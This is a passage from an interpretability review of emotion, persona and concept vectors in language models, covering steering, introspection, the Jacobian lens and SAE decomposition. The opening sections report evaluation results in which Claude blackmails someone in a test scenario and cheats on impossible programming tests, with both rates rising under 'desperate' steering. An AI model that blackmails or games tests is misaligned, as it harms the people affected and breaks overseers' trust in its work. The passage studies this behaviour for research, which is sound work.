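| Subtracting "desperate" | 0% |
| Adding "calm" | 0% |

The paper gives these figures for one scenario, but Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes 22% as the rate across a suite of scenarios.

Adding and subtracting the vectors had opposite effects, so it is unlikely that they simply damaged the model. A known weakness of centred emotion vectors is that they may only make the model's state more pleasant or unpleasant, but this alone doesn't explain the results, because adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector both reduced blackmail.

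Blackmail peaked when the team added the "angry" vector at a strength of about 0.025, then declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Subtracting the "calm" vector at 0.1 often had the same result. The blackmail rate can therefore fall without the model behaving any better.

The team also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of answers that cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated even though its text showed no sign of desperation. This is some of the best evidence that such a vector does more than make certain words more likely. If the vector only made words like "desperate" and "urgent" more likely, those words would have appeared in the text, and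 it is hard to see why the model would have cheated more.

### Replications on open models

Two replications found similar emotion vectors in other models, but neither clearly reproduced the effects of steering. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B with the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories. The expected emotion had the highest score in 9 of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. When only a number in the prompt changed, 19 of 24 trends went in the expected direction.

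Steering Llama had the opposite of the expected effect. Adding vectors for emotions that went with preferred activities lowered the scores of the steered activities, and the correlation across emotions was −0.96. The effects were also much smaller than in Claude. Adding "content" lowered Llama's scores by 4.6 points on average, while adding "blissful" raised Claude's by 212. Claude's scores covered a range 3.6 times as wide, which explains only a small part of the difference.

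Hong attributes the reversal to Llama suppressing unsafe activities under positive steering. The interventions may also have differed in strength, because Hong steered at a single layer and Sofroniew and colleagues steered across several. Whatever the cause, a vector that accurately detects an emotion can shift a model's choices in the opposite direction from the one expected.

*Gemotions* repeats the extraction on Gemma 4 31B, using 171,000 stories. The main axis again separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine similarity of 0.974. In the blackmail test, the rate was 86% without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. These differences are in the expected directions, and *Gemotions* presents them as evidence of a causal effect, but chance could explain them. With 100 trials per condition,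 the standard error of a difference is about 5 percentage points, so even the largest gap, 9 points, is less than two standard errors. The high rate without steering also left little room for an increase.

The evidence that emotion vectors change decisions such as whether to blackmail someone therefore still comes mainly from one model.

### Concept injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) steered Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected "thought", a method called concept injection. Lindsey first told the models that an experimenter could inject such thoughts into their activations. The vector for a word was the activation after a request to talk about that word, minus the average activation for other words.

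To succeed, a model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, and then identify the concept. The order matters because steering makes a model talk about the concept, so a model that mentioned the word first could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer, two-thirds of the way through the model. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones made it write about the concept itself. When injected with "dust", for example, it described a speck of dust as if one were there.

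The same vectors did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. The model reported random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. But at a suitable strength, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one. The reverse of "bread" has no obvious meaning, so a vector doesn't need to stand for a recognisable concept to trigger detection.

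Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts to measure separately how often two large open models detected an injected vector and how often they identified its concept. Qwen3-235B detected at most 53.9% of injections, at layer 30, and correctly identified at most 13.9%, at layer 70. For Llama 3.1 405B, the maximums were 31.7% and 12.9%, both at layer 30. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had access to the content of the injected vector, its wrong guesses should at least resemble the right answer, but they didn't.

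Correct identification also dropped sharply when Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting the vector before the model began its answer. This suggests that the model names the concept largely because the vector is still steering it. Detection is also partly in doubt, because with an injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, though it reported injections more often.

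*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that several directions contribute to whether Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept vector. Injection worked best at layer 37 of 62. If detection depended only on a vector's component along some "yes" direction, swapping that component between easily and rarely detected concepts should reverse their detection rates. The swap lowered the rate for easily detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything except that component lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%.

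The model may also report an injection in response to anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without intervening on the activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. Concept injection thus adds little evidence that a vector represents its concept. Ordinary steering can explain why the model names the concept, and the model can detect an injection without recognising what the vector stands for.

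### Persona vectors and unreliable steering

Persona vectors are concept vectors for character traits, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They, too, are usually computed as a difference in means between prompts that differ in the trait. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for sycophancy and evilness. Their own experiments changed sycophancy without using a sycophancy vector. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

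Steering can also fail on many questions even when its average effect is positive. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer that shows the trait. The average effect was positive, but steering made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun builds on a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that some behaviours could not be steered and that vectors often worked poorly when the prompts changed.

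Braun found two geometric properties that predict how well a dataset's vector will steer. One is how well the training examples agree on a direction. Each example gives the difference between the activation with the answer that shows the trait and the activation with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose one trait has the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). All four differences are equally long, and both averages point along the first axis. But the first average, (3, 0), is close in direction to both of its examples, while the second, (1, 0), is far in direction from both of its own.

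If all the differences have the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector is the steering vector's length divided by the length of a difference. This average is 0.95 for the first trait and 0.32 for the second. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, so the average cosine would be about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, so it would be below about 0.25.

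The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means divided by their typical spread. When the groups overlap heavily, no single shift can move most of one group to where the other lies. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction is too simple to capture how the model represents the behaviour.

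That explanation fits the variation between datasets, but steering can be unreliable even when the differences within a dataset agree. Adding instructions to the training prompts made these differences agree much more closely, yet the resulting vectors steered no better on average. The instructions may have given the examples something in common that had little to do with the trait.

### Why a readable direction may not steer

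Linear probes in *AxBench* detected concepts well but steered poorly, and vectors for mathematical concepts steer only weakly. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability P of a set of words associated with it. For a small push along a vector,

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

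Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of likely next tokens relative to each other. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. Alignment is the correlation between how much each token's score changes and whether the token belongs to the concept. If it is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

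Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In any given context, the later layers respond mainly to a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions, but a probe can also separate texts along the other 99%. Difference-in-means vectors had 26% more capacity than linear probes and 90% more than random directions, which helps explain why they steer better than probes.

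The effect of adding a vector also depends on the context. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by the vector went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. A grief vector can therefore easily change how a story about a hospital ends, but it will have much less effect in the middle of a telephone number.

The direction that best promotes a concept also changes with the context. For most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, even in the later layers. When Shafran and Geva moved a direction from one context to another, it kept at most 40% of its alignment. This weakens the case for one direction per concept, although their measure covers only the next few words. A vector might still have a consistent effect beyond those words, such as on whether a character in a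 story survives.

They compared contexts in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low, and low alignment could reverse the effect. They also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. Depending on the model, these steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, while their detection accuracy was only slightly lower (90.4% compared with 93.8%). Much of what makes a direction useful for detecting a concept can therefore be irrelevant to steering.

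### From a steering effect to a representation

*Latent Introspection* (2026) treats the fact that a "cat" vector makes a model talk about cats as confirmation that the vector captures the concept. To conclude that a vector is the model's representation of a concept, one needs five premises:

1. Adding the vector at some strength makes the model express the concept.
2. The text stays fluent, and random vectors or vectors for other concepts don't have the same effect.
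3. The model normally uses this vector to produce the behaviour.
4. No very different vector would do the same.
5. The vector carries the whole concept.

Good steering experiments establish the first two. They show that adding the vector is enough to produce the effect at the tested strength and in the tested contexts. The model could still have only token-level features, because a sum of features for "funeral", "widow" and "ashes" would also make it write about grief. Results such as the cheating without emotional language make a sum of token-level features less plausible, but the vector could still be a sum of several broader features, only one of which affects cheating.

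The steering strength matters for the third premise. According to Hong, the cosines between activations and emotion vectors in Claude's number test ranged from about −0.08 to 0.08, so up to 8% of an activation's length lay along a vector without any steering. The strength of 0.05 in the blackmail test is within that range, but the 0.5 in the preference test is about six times its upper end. A model may respond to such a large addition in a way it never does otherwise.

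The blackmail test provides some evidence that the model normally uses the "desperate" vector. Versions of the prompt that led to more blackmail also activated the vector more, and subtracting it reduced the blackmail rate to zero. But subtracting a fixed amount can create an opposite state instead of just removing the existing desperation. A better test would swap the component along the vector between a prompt that often leads to blackmail and one that rarely does, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged.

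The fourth premise often fails. Braun made vectors for the same traits from seven kinds of prompt. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors steered about equally well on average. This is possible because vectors can share a small effective part and differ in everything else. Suppose two vectors share an effective part of length 1, and each also has a part of length 3 that has no effect on the later layers. If the parts of length 3 are perpendicular to each other and to the effective part, the two vectors have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, but identical effects. Researchers likewise first reported that refusal was one direction, and later that it was several.

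Steering can't establish the fifth premise, because it tests only the behaviours that researchers measure. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion along one set of directions and the other participant's emotion along another, nearly perpendicular set. Their vectors, which were built from stories, mostly match the speaker's set. A grief vector built this way could steer the assistant's own words effectively and still miss most of what the model represents about a grieving user while the assistant is answering.

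## Decomposition experiments: splitting a concept vector into word-linked and learned features

A grief vector could be the model's own direction for grief or a sum of features for "funeral", "widow" and "ashes". In either case, adding it can make the model write about funerals. Decomposition experiments try to tell these cases apart by splitting the vector into parts and testing each part separately. This requires a dictionary of possible parts, for which researchers have used vocabulary directions, which are token-level features by definition, and SAE latents.

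### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Gangloff uses to compute vocabulary directions. It starts from a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Each entry is how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the table has about 16.8 million entries.

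The layers in between are non-linear, so every text gives a different table. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Within each text, they average over every position t where the change could occur and every position t′ from there on where it could have an effect:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(earlier layer, t)

This gives one matrix J for each layer. Multiplying an activation h by J approximates what the remaining layers would do to it in a typical text. The model's output rule then scores every token. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of token y is

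γ(y)·(J h) = (Jᵀ γ(y))·h

where γ(y) is the token's output vector. The vector Jᵀγ(y) is therefore the vocabulary direction for y at that layer.

Averaging separates a direction's general effect from effects specific to one context. Suppose a small push along a direction raises the score of "funeral" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. The same push raises the score of "Tuesday" by 2 in the first text and lowers it by 2 in the second. The averages are 2 and 0, so the lens links the direction only to "funeral". Because the average includes later positions, it also captures words that the model might produce several sentences later.

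The lens can therefore pick up words that the model never outputs. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model outputs only "8". The rankings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show the next token.

### From vocabulary directions to the J-space

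A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write an activation as a weighted sum of vocabulary directions. For example, in a two-dimensional space with vocabulary directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions and also about 1.41 times the third.

Gurnee and colleagues choose between such sums by allowing only a few directions, each with a positive or zero weight. They use the term "J-space" for the set of points that these sums can reach. With a limit of one direction, the J-space in the example consists of three rays from the origin, and (1, 1) lies almost exactly on the third. With a limit of k directions, it consists of one cone for each choice of k tokens. Without a limit, the vocabulary directions could usually reproduce any activation.

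Gurnee and colleagues split a vector by looking for the nearest point in the J-space. Checking every combination of tokens would take far too long, so they use gradient pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and readjusts the weights as it goes. The point it finds is the J-space part of the vector, and the rest is the remainder.

In the middle layers of Claude, about 25 vocabulary directions are typically active beyond what chance would produce. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation variance. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the number of concepts is lower than 25, because several of the words often describe the same thing.

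A further experiment supports this. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 animals instead, the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after Claude had read only "shark". After a few more animals, nearly all 80 words were present, including those Claude had not read yet. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the category through the words that belong to it. If so, a broad concept like "animal" can appear in the J-space as a set of word directions.

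### Splitting concept vectors in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues computed concept vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as Lindsey did for concept injection, with 100 other concepts as the baseline. They then split each vector, allowing 16 vocabulary directions for the J-space part, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

They tested the two parts by asking the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with an item that had not been among its ten most likely answers, for example replacing soccer with rugby. They did this separately with the plain vocabulary directions, the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, and the remainders, keeping the size of the change the same. They counted a swap as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

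A second experiment used questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. For each intermediate concept, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over several prompts that imply it in different ways, then subtracted the average across all the concepts. This time they allowed 25 vocabulary directions, which accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. A swap counted as successful if the model's top answer changed to match the new concept, for example from 8 legs to 6 after a swap from spider to ant.

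| What the swap changed | New item reaches top five | Answer follows new intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vocabulary directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, they changed the remainder but kept the relevant vocabulary directions at their original values in every layer. The remainder then had almost no effect, so its previous effect came mostly from later layers turning it into vocabulary directions.

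The first experiment is partly circular. Vocabulary directions are defined as the ones that make the model more likely to output a word, so we should expect them to control which word it outputs. The second is more informative because the model never outputs "spider" or "ant". Swapping the intermediate concept also worked best at earlier layers than those where swapping the answer worked best, by a median of about 17 percent. This suggests that the model first uses the concept and then computes the answer, and that the swap doesn't work just because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

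Nanda and two collaborators reproduced some of the wider results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but did not clearly reproduce this result. In their questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, which a simple vector already relates. Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the replication had errors or because Qwen is a weaker model. The replication did not include the variance split, and the evidence for that comes from Claude.

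### The geometry of a 6.5% share

The J-space part has 6.5% of the concept vector's variance. Variance here is squared length, so if the whole vector has length 1, the J-space part has length √0.065, or about 0.25. The J-space part is the point in a cone nearest to the concept vector, so the remainder is at a right angle to it and has length √0.935, or about 0.97.

The cosine between the whole vector and the remainder is therefore also 0.97, so by the usual measure they are almost the same vector. They would probably score most texts similarly, yet the remainder hardly changes the model's output. So a high cosine between two concept vectors is weak evidence that they have the same effect.

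In the original vector, the remainder is about 3.8 times as long as the J-space part, so the equal-sized swaps give the J-space part a large boost. They show that a unit of length has far more effect in the J-space than outside it. They don't directly show how much each part contributes when someone adds the whole vector, although the last row of the table suggests that the remainder works mainly through the J-space in that case too.

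The J-space part's 6.5% share of the variance may be close to what chance would produce, because a big dictionary will contain a few directions that happen to fit any vector. The best 16 of 100,000 random directions would capture about 6% of the variance of an unrelated vector in 4,096 dimensions, and about 1.5% in 16,384 dimensions. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is unclear which figure is closer. The contrast between 59% and 5% in the swaps is much better evidence than the share of variance that the J-space part is special.

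### What the other 93% might be

Some of the remainder may be unrelated to the concept. Each vector in the first experiment came from a single prompt, so it also reflects the word's spelling, frequency and number of tokens. The larger share of 10–15% for the intermediate concepts fits this explanation, since averaging over several prompts removes such details. But Gurnee and colleagues also allowed more directions for those concepts, which would raise the share anyway.

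Requiring positive weights could push some of the concept into the remainder. If a vector for grief is the difference between sad and joyful stories, it contains a negative amount of joy, which no positive combination of perpendicular word directions can express. This matters less for the vectors in Claude, because subtracting an average over 100 concepts removes only about a hundredth of each concept.

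Other parts of the remainder probably represent properties that the model uses without being ready to name them. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for properties such as past tense and removed their J-space parts. Text in the past tense raised the score on the remainder by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past raised the word's rank but hardly affected the score on the remainder.

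The language of a text shows the same division. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So no single direction accounts for everything the model does with the fact that a text is Spanish. A vector computed from Spanish texts would combine at least two parts with different uses, and adding more of the vector would not reveal which part had which effect.

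Much of what lies outside the J-space is simpler still. Gurnee and colleagues compared vocabulary directions with the latents of an SAE and found that most latents didn't align with any small set of words. The worst-aligned latents mainly tracked syntax and formatting, such as the loop variable in code or the first digit of a page range in a citation. Even after excluding latents that directly promote the next token, they found that at most about 15% of the dictionary passed their test for alignment with the J-space.

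### Concepts that have no token

A concept can also end up in the remainder because it has no token of its own. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. The concept appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. Gurnee and colleagues add that some abstract concepts may be spread over so many words that the lens can't show them clearly, even if the model represents each as one direction.

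Nanda thinks it highly unlikely that the model's concepts match tokens one to one. For example, many models write each digit of a number as a separate token, but a model that gets 22 as an intermediate result may well have a direction for it. The concepts the lens can show also depend on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda and colleagues found these tokens on ambiguous lines, including puns and the start of poems. Subtracting their directions made Qwen less likely to notice a pun. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing but have no token that reveals it.

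Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions to longer expressions. In the first, the template lens, they used about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it, and they averaged the activations just before the word would appear. The vector for w is

t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (mean for w − overall mean)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The bracket on the right is the usual centred concept vector. Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks it along directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Take the grief vector from the three-dimensional example, which had 3 units of grief and 1 of formality. If formality has a variance of 4 and grief a variance of 1, and they are uncorrelated, the result is 3 units of grief and only 0.25 of formality.

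These vectors worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. Swapping the "Tchaikovsky" vector for the "Beethoven" vector changed the nationality that Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the directions for the first token of each name did not. A corrected difference in means can therefore give a usable direction for something that isn't a token, which is good evidence against the view that only tokens have directions. However, the direction is still tied to one word, and it tends to show the model's eventual answer too early because it captures anything that predicts the word.

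The second extension, the oracle lens, trains one model to propose phrases for an activation and another to turn the phrases into vectors. On Claude Haiku 4.5, ten phrases of four tokens explained 31% of the variance on average. This isn't comparable with the 6–7%, because it was measured on whole activations, rescaled so that all directions vary equally. Phrases can show how concepts relate, which a list of words can't. For an activation from a message by a user who had taken too much of a painkiller, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic and".

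### A set of directions for a bicycle

If one vocabulary direction captures too little of a concept, several might capture more. Huang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* on vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They expected a concept to be spread over more words in these models than in a text model, because a photograph of a bicycle contains no token for "bicycle".

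The experiments used sets of directions built in two ways. The first method collects directions for forms of the concept's name, such as "bicycle", "Bicycle", "bike" and translations. The second method starts from the activation for an image, subtracts the average for other concepts under the same question, and repeatedly picks the vocabulary direction that best explains what is left. For a bicycle, the first 15 picks include "bicycle", "bike" and "road". The next ten add "riders" and "handle", and the ten after that add "gravel" and "fork".

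In Qwen3-VL-8B, both kinds of set reconstructed the activation better than the name alone, the picked sets by a wide margin. The word forms were easier to read off directly, since more of them ranked among the top ten. For the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked only 116th but had the third-largest weight in the reconstruction, at 22.6 compared with 42.1 for "Canada". A ranked list of words can therefore leave out a direction that makes up a good part of the activation.

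Huang and Wang then tested whether the model uses these directions. They showed it one flag, such as Canada's, and replaced the part of its activations along the directions for Canada and Australia with the same part from a run with the Australian flag. This changed nearly every answer about which country the flag belonged to, even when they used only the directions from each country's name. For questions about the capital, the widest set of word forms, which gave about eight directions per country, changed fewer than half of the answers. Five selected directions per country changed nearly all of them, although Huang and Wang had excluded the names of the capitals.

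The name is thus enough to control what the model calls the country, but the model relies on more than the name to compute something from the country. This is evidence against treating a concept as one vocabulary direction, but weaker evidence that the chosen words are parts of the concept. With one picture per country, "maple" may come from the leaf on the flag rather than from what the model knows about Canada, and "gravel" may come from the path in a photograph. The chosen directions could also overlap with features of the capital that have no token, and leaving out the capital's name wouldn't remove those features.

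### Learned features split and absorb

Unlike vocabulary directions, SAE latents can represent concepts that have no token. Gurnee and colleagues describe a latent that responds to many kinds of limits, including in the phrases "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model isn't about to output the word "limit". This latent looks much more like a concept than a token-level feature.

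But the latents an SAE learns depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the same small language model. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger one had three, for letters, for digits and for strings that encode ordinary text, an effect called feature splitting. A grief latent could similarly split into one for losing a parent and one for losing a pet. The number of latents that make up a concept vector therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

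Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One responds to words that begin with S, but not to "short", because another latent, specific to "short", represents its first letter instead. Someone who saw only the first latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't register the first letter of "short".

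The training objective favours this because it penalises the total strength of the active latents. Suppose "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and each is present at strength 1. Using a separate latent for each gives a penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Since every "short" begins with S, combining them loses no information. The same could happen to the parts of a concept vector. If "funeral" nearly always comes with grief, the SAE can reduce the penalty by including grief in its "funeral" latent, and the vector will then look more word-linked than the model's own representation is.

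### When an SAE misreads a steering vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that passing a steering vector through an SAE gives a misleading picture of what the vector contains, for two reasons.

The first is that a steering vector is an unusual input for an SAE. SAEs are trained on activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it lacks whatever the two sides share and is usually much shorter. An SAE latent becomes active only when its input passes a threshold, so a component of 1.5 disappears if the threshold is 2, even when it is a large part of the steering vector. The SAE's constant offsets, which suit ordinary activations, can also switch on latents unrelated to the vector. Making the vector longer would get its components past the thresholds, but it wouldn't restore the missing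 shared part.

The second reason is that SAE latents can't have negative strengths. Suppose an SAE has perpendicular latents for grief, joy and storytelling. Their average strengths are (5, 0, 6) on sad stories and (0, 5, 6) on joyful ones, so the steering vector corresponds to (5, −5, 0). Even if the thresholds cause no problems, the SAE outputs (5, 0, 0), which loses half of the variance and has a cosine of only 0.71 with the original vector. A reader would learn that the vector adds grief, but not that it also removes joy.

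A better approach is to pass each text through the SAE before subtracting. The SAE then receives ordinary activations, and the difference between two strengths can be negative. In the example, this gives the correct (5, −5, 0). Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*. They compare the latents active on contrasting prompts and steer with the ones that differ.

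It solves both problems that Mayne and colleagues identify, but the decomposition still has others. An SAE reproduces each activation with some error, so the concept vector also contains a difference in mean error that no latent accounts for. If the SAE has no latent for some aspect of grief, that aspect ends up in the error, where it has no label. Splitting and absorption also remain, since they affect the latents themselves. The decomposition gives a reasonable list of candidate latents, but researchers still have to add or remove each one to see what it does.

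### Atomic features and mixtures

Splitting and absorption raise the question of whether a smallest set of features exists. A feature is atomic if it can't be divided into features that the model varies separately, and a mixture is a combination of atomic features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. Many latents could be divided into other features. For example, a latent for Einstein was largely a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

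We would expect this from the loss calculation above. If an SAE has room for another latent, it can lower its loss by adding one for a combination that occurs often, even when it already has latents for the parts. The number of active latents therefore doesn't prove how many features the model is using.

Whether two features are separate depends on how they vary. Suppose every activation that contains direction a also contains the same amount of direction b, and b never appears without a. No amount of such data can show that there are two features, so for practical purposes a + b is one feature. If some texts produce activations that contain only a, the two can be distinguished. A theory that concepts are mixtures of separate features therefore also implies that those features vary separately across texts.

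### One unit or an average over a bundle

The same test applies to a concept vector. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for "funeral", "widow" and "ashes", and reads three texts about grief. If grief is a bundle of these separate features, each text might activate a different one, giving activations of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). If grief is a single direction with equal components along all three, each text might give (1, 1, 1). The mean is (1, 1, 1) in both cases, so the concept vector is the same and decomposes into the same three parts with the same weights.

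The bundle and the unit differ only in individual texts. In the bundle, each text has a cosine of 0.58 with the vector. Removing the vector's direction from (3, 0, 0) leaves (2, −1, −1), so most of the funeral feature remains and the other two become negative. In the unit, each text has a cosine of 1 with the vector, and removing the direction leaves nothing. A study that decomposes one vector per concept can't distinguish the two cases, however good its dictionary is. It would have to measure the parts across many texts and check whether they rise and fall together.

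Some results do favour the view that a model represents a concept as a single unit. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), one swap from "France" to "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. If the model had a separate copy of the country for each question, the swap should have changed at most one answer. This fits the argument that a concept direction is most useful when many parts of a model need the concept. Nanda points out that a concept may not have such a direction if only one part of the model produces it and only one other part uses it.

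The results vary by concept. In the full experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words such as "three" and "five" never gave the right answer at normal strength. Swaps were less successful when the original word's direction was less active beforehand. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or it may have directions for them that don't match the words.

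In the early part of the middle layers, the SAE latents that lined up best with the J-space had an even stronger effect on the next feed-forward layer than the vocabulary directions did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such latents may be closer to the directions the model really uses, since they don't have to correspond to single tokens. If so, the underlying units would be concepts that often have a name, and the vocabulary directions would approximate them with the closest single tokens.

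The bundle reading fits broad concepts better. Claude represented a list of animals through dozens of animal words, and its representation of a text's tense or language had one part that it could name and another that it used to write. For grief, both readings could be true. The model could have a direction close to the word "grief" that it can report and reason with, along with features for funerals, widows and a sad tone that vary from text to text. A difference in means would add all of these together, and most of its length could come from features that the model never uses when asked what the text is about.

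## Geometric measurements: when a concept needs more than one direction

One direction is enough to represent how intense grief is, because intensity is a matter of degree. The days of the week instead form a cycle of seven. When researchers measured how language models arrange such values, they found shapes that don't fit on a line. But researchers can also easily count too many dimensions, because noisy estimates of a single direction vary along many dimensions.

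### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Neighbouring days are then about 51.4 degrees apart. The cosine is 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday, −0.22 between Monday and Wednesday, and −0.90 between Monday and Thursday.

When the circle is centred on the origin, the seven points add up to zero, so their average gives no single vector for "day of the week". In a real model the centre needn't be at the origin, so subtracting the mean of other texts from the mean of weekday texts can still give a useful vector. That vector points to the centre of the circle, so it can be used to detect that a text mentions a weekday, but not which one.

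Moving to the next day is a rotation, and adding a single vector can't do this for every day. Taking the step seven times leads back to the starting day, so the vector would have to be zero. For the same reason, no single vector can turn every word into its opposite. The step from Monday to Tuesday, for example, is about (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday instead of Saturday.

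Each day has its own direction for reading. Projecting onto Monday's vector gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. Writing is harder, because adding one unit of Monday's vector to Thursday's gives a point whose angle is only halfway between Tuesday's and Wednesday's. It takes about three units to get close to Monday's angle.

### Irreducible features

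A concept that occupies two dimensions may still be two one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the retitled version of the paper on weekday circles, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler parts. There are two ways to split a feature into parts a and b:

- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)·p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
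- The feature is a mixture of parts that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. Their example is a set of dog breeds with one direction each.

Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one part reduces uncertainty about the other, so the index is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, or around a flat surface in higher dimensions. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

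The circle has a low mixture index because a line can pass through at most two of the seven days, or 29% of the points if all days are equally common. If seven dog breeds lie along perpendicular directions, six have zero strength along the first breed's direction, so 86% of the points fit in one band.

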